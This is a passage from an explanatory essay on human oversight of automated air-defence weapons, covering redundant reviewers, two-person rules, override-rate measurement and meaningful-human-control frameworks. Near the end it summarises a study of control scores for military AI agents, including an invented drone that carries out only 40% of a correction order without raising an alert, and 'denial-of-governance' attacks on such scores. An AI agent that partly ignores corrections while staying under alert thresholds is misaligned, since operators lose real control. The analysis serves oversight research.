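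In effect, the pilots were a second channel that shared a cause of failure with the first. The false reading activated MCAS and helped to produce the confusing alerts that made MCAS harder to counter. As an invented example, suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 flights, and pilots in a quiet simulator fail to correct the result once in 100 attempts. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one disaster in 10 million flights. If the alerts raise the pilots' failure rate to one in three, the true figure is one in 300,000.

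After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and stay inactive if they disagree. This prevents more wrong activations but makes MCAS unavailable more often, which is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

### When another safeguard makes things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that major accidents are almost inevitable in some systems, whatever their operators do to improve safety. These systems have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody anticipated, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Safeguards can add to the problem because each one brings more parts, connections and alarms. For example, a sensor that compares two radars can itself fail and shut down both.

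The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about nuclear security. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he warned that adding a component can create a fault that makes all the components fail. Redundancy can also encourage people to lower their standards elsewhere. For example, Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion that projects could buy mail-order software from hobbyists if several programs voted.

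Safety engineers reply that complexity and tight coupling are design choices, and that simpler designs can often do the same job. They also point out that a safeguard can limit harm even if nobody predicted the cause. A hand-operated switch that cuts power to the battery's gun works whether the fault is in the radar, the classifier or the network.

The beta-factor example suggests that the engineers are usually right about a first backup, and that Perrow's warning matters more for later ones. With *p* at 1 in 100 and *β* at 10%, a second parallel channel prevents about nine failures in every 1,000 demands. Its wiring and switching would have to cause about as many new failures to cancel the benefit. A third channel prevents only about one more failure in 12,000 demands, so even a rare new fault could make it harmful. But Perrow was most concerned about interactions that nobody foresees, which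 are missing from any such estimate. Designers can't add them to it because there is no agreed scale for interactive complexity or tight coupling.

For the battery, an infrared camera with a simple display would probably be a better addition than a second classifier that uses the same radar. The camera would catch some errors that the radar and classifier share, and the reviewer could still use it if the classifier failed. It would need its own power supply and connection to the reviewer's screen. The designers would also have to test it in fog and heavy rain, which could impair the camera and the radar at once.

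## Second operators, crews and two-person rules

An infrared camera would give the battery's reviewer new evidence, but many organisations add a second person instead. Airliners carry two pilots, hospitals have two nurses check high-risk drugs, and the European Union's AI Act is due to require two people to verify some biometric matches. If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong flags and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%, but people who do the same job side by side rarely make independent errors.

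If both reviewers look at the same display and the radar gives a helicopter's speed wrongly, neither can see the error. Both may also check the classifier less because they have watched it get things right for months. Rank can also suppress a second opinion. At Tenerife airport in 1977, the flight engineer of a KLM jumbo jet asked whether another airliner was still on the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, dismissed the question and continued the take-off. The two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

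Colleagues may also rely on each other. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others do it with them. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), loafing is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague performs well, and when people duplicate each other's work. These conditions could easily apply to a second reviewer at the battery.

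### Putting a number on dependence

Safety analysts for nuclear plants can allow for this with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. It has five levels of dependence between one person's error and the next person's. In the table, *N* is the chance that the second person would make the error working independently. The last two columns apply the formulas to the battery, where *N* is 30%.

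| Dependence | Chance that the second person errs if the first has | Second reviewer also misses the wrong flag | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 30% | 9% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 33.5% | 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 40% | 12% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 65% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

In the formulas, the second person sometimes repeats the first person's error and otherwise works independently. The second person repeats the error one time in 20 at low dependence, one time in seven at moderate dependence, and half the time at high dependence. An analyst judges the level from factors such as whether the two people work close together in time and place and use the same cues.

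Dependence between reviewers matters more when each reviewer makes few errors. If each missed only 1% of wrong flags, two independent reviewers would both miss one in 10,000. Low dependence would raise that to about one in 1,700, and high dependence to about one in 200. The beta factor has the same effect on redundant machines.

### The price of a second approval

Suppose the battery may fire only if both reviewers approve. With a single attentive reviewer, it engages 1.2 harmless objects per 100 tracks. Two reviewers would cut that to about 0.4 if they erred independently, or 0.8 if their errors had high dependence. But either reviewer can now wrongly refuse a threat, so the number of hostile objects not engaged rises from about 2.0 to 2.9 if the reviewers are independent, or to 2.4 if their wrong refusals have the same high dependence.

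The second approval would also raise the review work in a raid from 104 seconds per minute to 207, so the base would need five reviewers on duty instead of three to keep each below the 70% limit. Staffing five posts around the clock takes about 21 people. The two reviewers would have to work at the same time, because reviewing one after the other would take 30 of the 40 seconds available for each flag and leave 10 for everything else.

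### What a second person added in experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with individuals in an experiment published in 2000. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment and gives the details. In a simple flight simulation, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. An automated aid failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions that reliable instruments contradicted. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems.

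Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people had each missed 31% of the unreported events independently, both would have missed only about 10%, so the pairs performed almost as if their errors were completely dependent. Part of the reason may be that a co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to speak up for it to count.

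In a parallel study published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that crews of professional pilots also made these errors. The study is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a second pilot because, according to Skitka, it had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone.

Neither experiment measured how carefully people checked. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this in a simulated chemical plant in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants had to do three tasks at once. One was to verify an automated controller's 144 decisions by opening two readings for each. Half the participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner behind a partition was verifying the same decisions and that only their joint result would count.

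Participants who worked alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and those with a partner checked 85. The two members of a pair together covered 125 different decisions, not significantly more than one person alone. If both had worked as hard as people working alone, and had chosen what to check independently, they would have covered about 137. The shortfall came from lower effort, since two people who each checked 85 decisions at random would have covered only about 120. THERP's formulas do not account for lower effort unless the analyst also raises *N*.

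In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer automation failures than people who worked alone, and the pairs' combined performance was again no better than one person's. If the battery's reviewers also caught a quarter fewer wrong flags, each would miss 47.5% instead of 30%. At high dependence, both reviewers would miss the same wrong flag 35% of the time, so the pair would do worse than one attentive reviewer, who would miss 30%.

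People may also search less attentively after a machine has searched. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the session but missed five defects in the last quarter. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students who followed the robot found 3.3.

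Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board, so the team suspects that those who inspected boards after the robot were looking without paying full attention. If so, the battery's commander could not detect the problem by timing how long reviewers look at a track. But the result rests on five defects and a small sample, and *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments with human-AI teams, found that AI's effect on loafing varied with the conditions.

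### When a second person helps

Cymek's 2024 experiments had a much better result. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E hidden in visual noise. In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second inspector of a pair, and second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. A person alone found 40% of the targets. Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, and these pairs found 71%, slightly more than the roughly 64% expected from two people working independently. Pairs spent about twice as long on each image as a person alone and made 3.0 false alarms per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for a person alone.

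In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first. They spent less time on each image than first inspectors did (7.0 seconds against 8.9) and made far fewer false alarms. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter, the second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine targets, about the same as people who worked alone. The pairs' combined results were about as good as in the first experiment.

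The results may differ from those in the chemical plant because the image inspectors had no other task. An inspector who finds only 40% of the targets also leaves many for a second person to find, whereas people who worked alone in the plant already checked 78% of the decisions. In another experiment with competing tasks, by Cymek and Manzey, second checkers reduced their effort when they could see a colleague's nearly faultless results. A raid is more like the plant, because each reviewer has too much to do.

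In a 2026 trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals did a task from their own job, giving simulated drug doses that contained planted errors. They detected 66.3% of the errors when one nurse checked and 77.7% when two checked separately. THERP's formula for high dependence between two people predicts 77.5%. If the two nurses' checks had been fully independent, they would have caught 89%.

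The effect of double checking varied widely with nurses' experience. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, double checks raised the share of errors detected from 63% to 83%. Less experienced nurses detected 73% with a single check and 67% with a double check, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. They also caught fewer errors as the first checker of a pair than when they checked alone, which suggests loafing. Double checking took about five minutes longer per set of drugs, so a hospital might do better to reserve it for experienced nurses and dangerous drugs.

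Real wards may benefit less than this, because staff do not always check separately. Observers watched 3,563 drug administrations that required a double check and recorded an independent check in only 36. In most of the others, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. As *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out, two signatures on a form do not show that two people checked independently. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checking and 2.98 with single checking, or about one error avoided for every 1,160 medications.

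### Sagan's problem with redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the American Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan replied in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons:

- An extra guard might be a terrorist who helps attackers past all the others, which would be a shared failure.
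- Guards who know that others are watching may shirk.
- Managers who feel protected by the extra guards may take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

The battery's commander could easily overcompensate. At high dependence, a second reviewer cuts the number of harmless objects engaged by about a third. A commander who felt safer might then let the battery operate closer to the airport. If that increased harmless traffic by more than about 54%, the battery would engage more harmless objects than it did with one reviewer.

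Sagan illustrated shirking with a calculation in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. As Cymek and colleagues summarise it, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The result depends heavily on what the 15% means. If each extra reviewer lowers everyone's chance of catching a wrong flag by 15 percentage points, starting from 70%, two reviewers catch 80% of wrong flags between them, three catch 78% and four catch 68%. If each extra reviewer instead removes 15% of everyone's remaining chance, a crew does not do worse than one person until it has 15 members. Both calculations assume that reviewers' errors are independent.

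Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a security force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared failures. Because the simulation used Sagan's own assumptions, it shows that they can produce the effect, but not how often they do in practice. The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn agreed that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, but noted in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's argument does not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards, as Sagan himself acknowledged.

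### Protection against a malicious insider

Two-person rules also exist to stop deliberate harm, and the case for them is much stronger there. If one guard in 1,000 is malicious and each can act alone, a force of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one malicious guard, and a force of 200 has an 18% chance. Adding guards therefore raises the risk, which is Sagan's point about shared failures. If no guard can act without a partner, a malicious guard needs a malicious partner, and only one in a million randomly chosen pairs would consist of two malicious guards. The real risk is higher because conspirators may arrange to work together, but rotating partners makes that harder.

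American nuclear forces do not allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two officers in a missile launch centre must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This protection works even if one officer pays little attention to the data, because that officer still has to turn a key. An equally inattentive reviewer at the battery, however, would approve a wrong shot. A two-person rule is less useful against an insider who can deceive the other person, for instance with a forged order.

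In aviation, a second person can serve one of the two purposes without serving the other. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit, and in 2016 it let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. When one pilot left, the second person was often a flight attendant, who might open the door or call for help but could not check whether the remaining pilot was flying correctly.

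### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning centres had plenty of observers during the Cold War false alarms, but people resolved the first two mainly by checking evidence that did not come from the faulty equipment.

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise made a large Soviet missile attack appear on live screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Officers at other American command centres received the same data and saw the same attack. Officers at an additional centre with the same feed would have seen it too. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

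In June 1980, a failed computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused screens at other headquarters to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers made little sense, the screens in different places disagreed, and NORAD's sensors had detected no launch. The disagreement was useful because it suggested that the fault was in the messages.

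In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false before ground radar could check it. He distrusted the new system, and his independent evidence was his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The radars later detected nothing, and investigators blamed the alarm on sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later admitted that he had been far from certain, so the case also shows how much can depend on one person's judgement when the second source of evidence arrives late.

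For the battery, the second source has to arrive within 40 seconds. A telephone call to the airport might show whether an object is a helicopter, but probably not in time. A live feed of flight plans could show this within the limit.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Airlines and manufacturers have considered leaving one pilot at the controls while the other rests during the cruise, an arrangement known as extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines now add extra pilots on long flights so that crew members can take turns sleeping, and this arrangement could reduce the number needed. A further step would be to have only one pilot on board.

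A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, extended minimum-crew operations could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as present two-pilot operations. Its concerns included tiredness, a pilot becoming incapacitated without anyone noticing, grogginess in a colleague who has just woken up, and the loss of cross-checking. Toilet breaks are also a problem when nobody else is at the controls.

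That conclusion does not prove that flying with one pilot at the controls would be more dangerous. EASA put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard, which is reasonable when the existing arrangement has a very good record. Several of the concerns have little to do with checking. The second pilot is also a spare, which is valuable even if the two pilots tend to make the same mistakes. Aviation doctors have commonly accepted about a 1% chance a year that an airline pilot becomes incapacitated, or roughly once in a million hours, but they assume that another pilot can take over.

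The crew experiments are therefore a poor argument for removing a pilot, because they tested whether a second person catches more of an automated system's errors, not what happens when the first person is incapacitated. Similarly, under the approval design, the battery stops firing altogether if its only reviewer falls ill during a raid, so a second trained person nearby may be worth having even if that person reviews nothing on a normal day.

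### How to make a second check independent

The battery's second reviewer should have data that the first does not. While the first examines the radar track, the second could look at the infrared camera and a feed of flight plans. Neither reviewer would then see all the evidence, so the designers would have to test whether each could still judge a flag well enough.

Each reviewer should also answer before seeing the other's answer. Cymek's 2024 experiments found no clear advantage in hiding the first inspector's marks, but those inspectors had no other work and no senior colleague to contradict. In a raid, a busy lieutenant might see that a major has already approved. Hiding the major's answer removes one reason to agree and has no downside. The commander must decide in advance what happens if the reviewers disagree, since there will be no time for discussion. Holding fire suits a sector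 with civilian traffic, and firing may suit one where any object is almost certainly hostile.

Finally, each person should be accountable for their own checks. In the 2018 experiments, pairs outperformed individuals only when participants expected individual feedback. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* likewise found that people who expected feedback checked more than people who only knew they had a partner. Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The battery could score each reviewer separately on the simulated tracks in their queue and show them the results after the shift.

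Such a check takes too much time to use on every flag. The base could require it only in the sector nearest the airport, where a wrong shot would probably do the most harm. If one flag in five came from that sector, a raid would create 124 seconds of review work per minute, and three reviewers would each be busy 69% of the time.

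## Measuring the operator's awareness, reliance and power to intervene

Three reviewers who are each busy 69% of the time can keep up with their work, but that figure does not measure whether they understand what is in the sky, notice a wrong flag or can stop a shot. Researchers test these abilities separately, mostly in simulators, where they choose when the machine fails and know the right answer.

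### What the reviewer knows

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks about the situation. At the battery, the questions might be how many tracks are within five kilometres, which of them are probably civilian, and which will reach the no-fire sector in the next minute. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation respectively. The score is the share of questions the operator answers correctly, judged against the simulator's record.

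The score depends on which tracks the questions cover. Suppose a reviewer can answer 90% of questions about flagged tracks and 20% of questions about the others. If the questions cover all tracks evenly, the score is 36%, because the classifier flags only 23% of tracks. If half the questions concern flagged tracks, the score is 55%. Separate scores for flagged and unflagged tracks are more useful, since the 20% suggests that this reviewer would not notice a drone that the classifier had missed.

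SAGAT tests what operators remember, but good operators may not memorize some information because they know where to find it on the screen. The psychologist Francis Durso developed an alternative that leaves the screens on and times the answers. With either method, repeated questions can teach operators what to look at. Knowledge is also of limited use to a person who cannot act on it. The flight engineer at Tenerife rightly suspected that another aircraft was on the runway, but he could not stop the take-off.

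### Workload and trust

With the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, operators rate six things from 0 to 100 after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how badly they think they did, effort and frustration. In the original version, operators also compare the six in 15 pairs, each time picking the one that contributed more to their workload. The overall score is an average of the six ratings, each weighted by the share of the 15 comparisons in which the operator picked that item. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use a plain average.

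Suppose a reviewer rates a simulated raid 60, 10, 95, 40, 60 and 35, in the order above. The plain average is 50, which looks moderate. If the reviewer picks time pressure in all five of its pairs and physical demand in none, the weighted score could be 67. The 95 for time pressure is more informative than either overall score because it points to the 40-second deadline.

There is no agreed score above which workload becomes unsafe. A low score is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who has stopped checking will find the work easy. Researchers can tell whether a reviewer is still checking only if they measure performance as well.

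On trust questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "The system is reliable." A trust score means little unless researchers compare it with the machine's accuracy, because high trust is appropriate when the classifier is good but dangerous when it is bad. One way to test whether trust follows accuracy is to make a simulated classifier worse without telling reviewers and see whether their trust falls.

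Merritt and colleagues instead measured people's general tendency towards complacency, by giving ten new questions to 475 people online. The answers formed two groups, one about using automation to ease workload and the other about the need to monitor it. Only the monitoring answers were related to how complacent people expected to be in hypothetical situations, with a correlation of −0.42. That accounts for about 18% of the differences between people, and both measures were self-reported. The scale may be useful in research, but it is too weak a basis for choosing the battery's reviewers.

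### Why an override rate says little

Researchers measure reliance by counting how often people accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Organisations can more easily measure the override rate, which is how often people reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. This rate sets an upper limit on the share of wrong advice a reviewer can stop. About 17% of the battery's flags are wrong, so a reviewer who rejects 2% of flags can stop at most about 12% of the wrong ones, even if every rejection is correct.

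The share of wrong flags that a reviewer could stop by rejecting 2% of all flags depends on the classifier. With the improved classifier, 4% of flags are wrong, so the reviewer could stop at most half of them. With the faulty one, 68% are wrong, and the limit is 3%. The override rate could therefore stay at 2% while the reviewer goes from useful to nearly useless.

A high override rate proves even less, because it does not show which flags the reviewer rejected. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from work on radar, deals with this by separating the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to give one answer. It assumes that each flag gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong flags, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The reviewer rejects a flag when the impression passes a personal threshold. If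 both sets follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages is

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong flags rejected) − *z*(share of right flags rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who can't distinguish right flags from wrong ones has a *d′* of zero. The table compares four reviewers who work with the original classifier.

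| Reviewer | All flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 16% | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Less skilled | 16% | 40% | 11% | 1.0 |
| Rejects at random | 16% | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Skilled but reluctant | 2% | 11% | Under 0.1% | 2.2 |

The first three reviewers have the same override rate, although one of them never looks at the screen. The reluctant reviewer can tell correct flags from incorrect ones as well as the attentive reviewer can, but demands much stronger evidence before refusing a shot. More training in recognising helicopters would do little for the reluctant reviewer, who may need to be assured that nobody will be punished for an honest refusal. The less skilled reviewer needs training or a better display.

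These scores require someone to know which flags were wrong, and in real operations nobody may ever find out. The simulated tracks described earlier solve this, because the battery's staff know what each one represents. At one test for every ten real flags, collecting 50 tests takes about six hours on a quiet day. If a reviewer stops 35 of 50 planted errors, the true rate at which they stop errors could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. The tests measure only how the reviewer responds, so working out how far the final outcome depends on that person requires a separate measure based on information theory.

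Researchers can learn more about reliance if people answer before they see the machine's advice, as in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment. They can then count how often people who were wrong at first accept correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resist incorrect advice. Without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person relied on the machine or reached the same conclusion independently.

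### Timing the response to a planted failure

Noticing that the machine has broken down is different from catching single errors. Researchers test for it by planting a failure and recording how long the operator takes to first react (the detection time) and to gain effective control (the takeover time). They should also record whether the operator prevented the harm, since a fast reaction can be wrong.

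In the battery, the planted failure could be the fault that makes the classifier flag half of all harmless objects. On a quiet day, wrong flags would rise from about one every four minutes to one every 25 seconds. An attentive reviewer would still approve 30% of them, so the battery would engage a harmless object about every 80 seconds until someone reported the fault. If the reviewer took ten minutes to report it, the battery would engage about seven harmless objects. The commander could use that figure to set a time limit for reporting the fault.

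Average times can mislead because they leave out people who never notice the failure. If eight reviewers report the fault after two minutes and two never report it, the average is still two minutes. The percentage of all reviewers who report the fault within a fixed time limit takes those two into account. Participants who expect a failure also react faster than people would after months without one, so laboratory times are probably too short.

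### Controllability classes

The car industry already uses such shares to decide how much to rely on a person. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, classifies each hazard partly by whether drivers or others on the road could avoid the harm:

| Class | Share of people who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | 99% or more |
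| C2 | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine this class with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to assign an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, which determines how strictly they must develop the part. The requirements are less strict when more drivers can correct the failure. For a potentially fatal failure in a common driving situation, a C3 rating leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B.

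Testing is the weak point because the standard accepts 20 successes out of 20 as support for a C2 rating, although that result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 85% of drivers can cope. To show the same for 90%, a manufacturer would need 29 drivers to succeed without a failure, and for 99% it would need 299.

Participants in the NATO workshop where Miller proposed ethical neglect tolerance also suggested borrowing the controllability classes for military systems. Under the battery's veto design, an attentive reviewer stops 70% of wrong flags on a quiet day, which falls in class C3. In a raid, the reviewer reaches only 58% of flags and stops about 41% of the wrong ones. The designers would therefore have to make the classifier as safe as it would need to be without a reviewer.

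Weapons are harder to classify than cars because an enemy can create the situations that crews handle worst, so fewer crews may cope in battle than in a test. Slowing down is also usually a reasonable response in a car, whereas a crew under attack may have no safe option. Still, a defence ministry using the classes would have to state how many crews must succeed, under what conditions and within what time, which the phrase "meaningful human control" does not require.

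### Tracking and tracing

Those measures concern whether a person can stop something. Philosophers have asked more broadly when people are in control of a machine that acts without them. The most influential answer comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will, on which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and are properly their own, and derived two necessary conditions for such control.

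Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, in hypothetical situations as well as actual ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it did not track the difference its users cared about.

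The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects. That person does not have to be present when the system acts. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

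Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual shots, so a fully automatic weapon could in principle satisfy both. Meeting both does not guarantee good behaviour, because a system can track the reasons of a commander with criminal aims. People may also disagree about whose reasons count, and no test can settle that.

The battery's engineers could still test tracking by replaying a helicopter's track with and without rain on the radar and checking that the classifier's output stays the same. They could then replace the helicopter with an attack drone on the same course and check that the output changes. If all the hostile drones in the training data came from the north, a classifier might learn only to flag objects from the north. It could then score well on similar data and fail this test badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that someone must still decide how reliable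 the response has to be.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to bring the two conditions closer to engineering practice with four properties:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally acceptable use and stays within it.
- People and machines have compatible pictures of each other, the task and the surroundings.
- Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
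- Records link the machine's actions to the decisions of people who know they are responsible.

One check that follows from the third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The battery's reviewer has authority to refuse any flag but can examine only 58% of flags in time during a raid. Under the approval design, the reviewer should not be held responsible for hostile drones that get through because their flags were among the 42% nobody reviewed. That responsibility more plausibly lies with whoever decided to staff the post with one reviewer.

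The fourth property is also testable. An inspector could pick 20 shots from the log and ask the staff, for each one, who approved it, who set the classifier's threshold and who accepted its error rate. The inspector could then ask those people what the error rate is. The first property is harder to check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that judging whether a machine stays within its moral limits takes deliberation about the context rather than a yes-or-no check.

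*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) considers everyone who influences the system, not just the operator. The framework places the machine and its user at the centre, designers and trainers further out, and regulators and society beyond them. For each party, an analyst asks how it can exert control, whether it has the necessary knowledge, and how it can correct the system after something goes wrong. Calvert adds redundancy, which he says earlier theory left out.

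These questions would help the battery's commander find people whom a test of the reviewer would not cover, such as the contractor who updates the classifier, but they have no pass marks. Calvert describes an earlier method that scores tracing for automated cars by assessing how far each person can exert control. He finds tracking harder to capture and reports that research on measuring meaningful human control is still under way and tends to be specific to one field.

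### Feeling in control and being in control

A questionnaire would replace much of this work if operators could reliably tell when they were in control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether drivers' sense of control matches their behaviour. They based most of their questions on three of the four properties. They left out the fourth, the domain of acceptable use, because it stayed the same throughout the experiment.

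The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, drove in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. The car held its speed at 50 km/h, so participants controlled only the steering, and they had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. In four drives, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously (shared control). In another four, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough, and the automation resumed after the driver had let go for more than a second (traded control). At some point in each of these drives, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10.

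With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure sooner, used less force and kept a longer time margin before a possible collision. They also reported feeling more in control, so shared control was better on both behavioural and self-reported measures.

The behavioural measures and the ratings agreed much less once the analysis accounted for the type of control. The team predicted 15 links between a behavioural measure and a rating, and the data confirmed one. Drivers felt that the car understood them less when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. The time margin before a collision had no detectable relation to the sense of control. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of the prediction, possibly because a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge.

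The reversed result could be a fluke. With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce a significant result in most such studies, and this one was not especially strong (p = 0.014). The link between opposing forces and feeling misunderstood is more convincing (p = 0.001). Where the study found no link, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because the sample was small and only one question measured each feeling. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

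The confirmed link is a reason to be cautious about ratings, because drivers felt more understood when the automation resisted them less, even though it followed a recorded path and had no information about what they wanted. The battery's designers could similarly make reviewers feel more in control with a smoother screen, without giving them more time to decide. Interviews can reveal what annoys or confuses reviewers, but the commander should judge the reviewers' control by what they manage to stop.

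### Combining the measures into one score

Commanders and regulators would like a single number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, offer one for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They score a system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

| Dimension | What a high score requires | Weight |
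|---|---|---|
| Understand | Thorough analysis of the system's behaviour before use | 0.25 |
| Predict | A list of possible targets known in advance | 0.25 |
| Override | A means of aborting that is always available | 0.30 |
| Time | Hours between noticing an action and its becoming irreversible | 0.10 |
| Audit | A log that an outside body can review | 0.10 |

The pass mark rises with the chance that the target is civilian, from 0.875 at 85% to 0.98 at 100%. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative and did not base them on data or a panel of experts.

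A weighted total can hide a complete failure. A system that scores zero for time and 1 for everything else gets a total of 0.90, which passes at the lower mark. Its operators, like the crew of a Phalanx gun, would have a working switch but no time to use it. A system that kept no records would also get 0.90. If the weights were all 0.20, either system would score 0.80 and fail. Whether a system passes therefore depends on the weights, which nobody has calibrated.

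Nayak and colleagues recognise the problem, giving the example of a system that scores only 0.6 for override but still passes with a total of 0.88. They require a separate check of each dimension. But any system that meets the minimum on every dimension also passes on the total, so the total then adds nothing to the decision.

Their main finding is more reliable than their score, because all 11 of the state cyber operations they examined fell below the minimum on every dimension and would fail under any choice of weights. The one system that passed was hypothetical, with a score of 0.91. When three copies of a language model applied the same scoring rules, they agreed closely with each other but gave that system only 0.80 to 0.82, which is a fail. The copies' agreement is weak evidence that the rules are clear, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

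*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) avoids the trouble with weights by using the lowest of six measures as its Control Quality Score for military AI agents, which plan and act over long periods. The measures include how far the agent changes its behaviour when corrected, how recently the operator received an update and how much of a budget for irreversible actions remains. Below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it must revert to a predefined safe behaviour.

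The six measures still need a common scale, and the choice of scale can also hide a failure. In Sahoo's invented scenario, an operator tells a surveillance drone to stop watching a false target, and the drone redirects only 40% of the sensor time it should. The scheme divides that 0.4 by a target of 0.6 and gets 0.67. This is above the measure's alert level of 0.6, so there is no alert even though the drone failed to carry out most of the order. A different measure triggers the restrictions in this scenario. Sahoo lists calibration among the work still to do.

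A minimum can also be too strict. If the battery had a budget of 20 shots, the ninth would take the score below 0.6 and stop the battery from firing. In a raid, one reviewer would approve nine shots in under three minutes, and might have judged every flag correctly. An enemy could use cheap decoys to force this stop. Sahoo foresees such attacks and calls them "denial-of-governance".

The commander could set a minimum for each measure instead of using a single score. The minimums in the table are invented. So are the results, except those for wrong flags, right flags and the raid, which follow from the battery's existing numbers for one reviewer.

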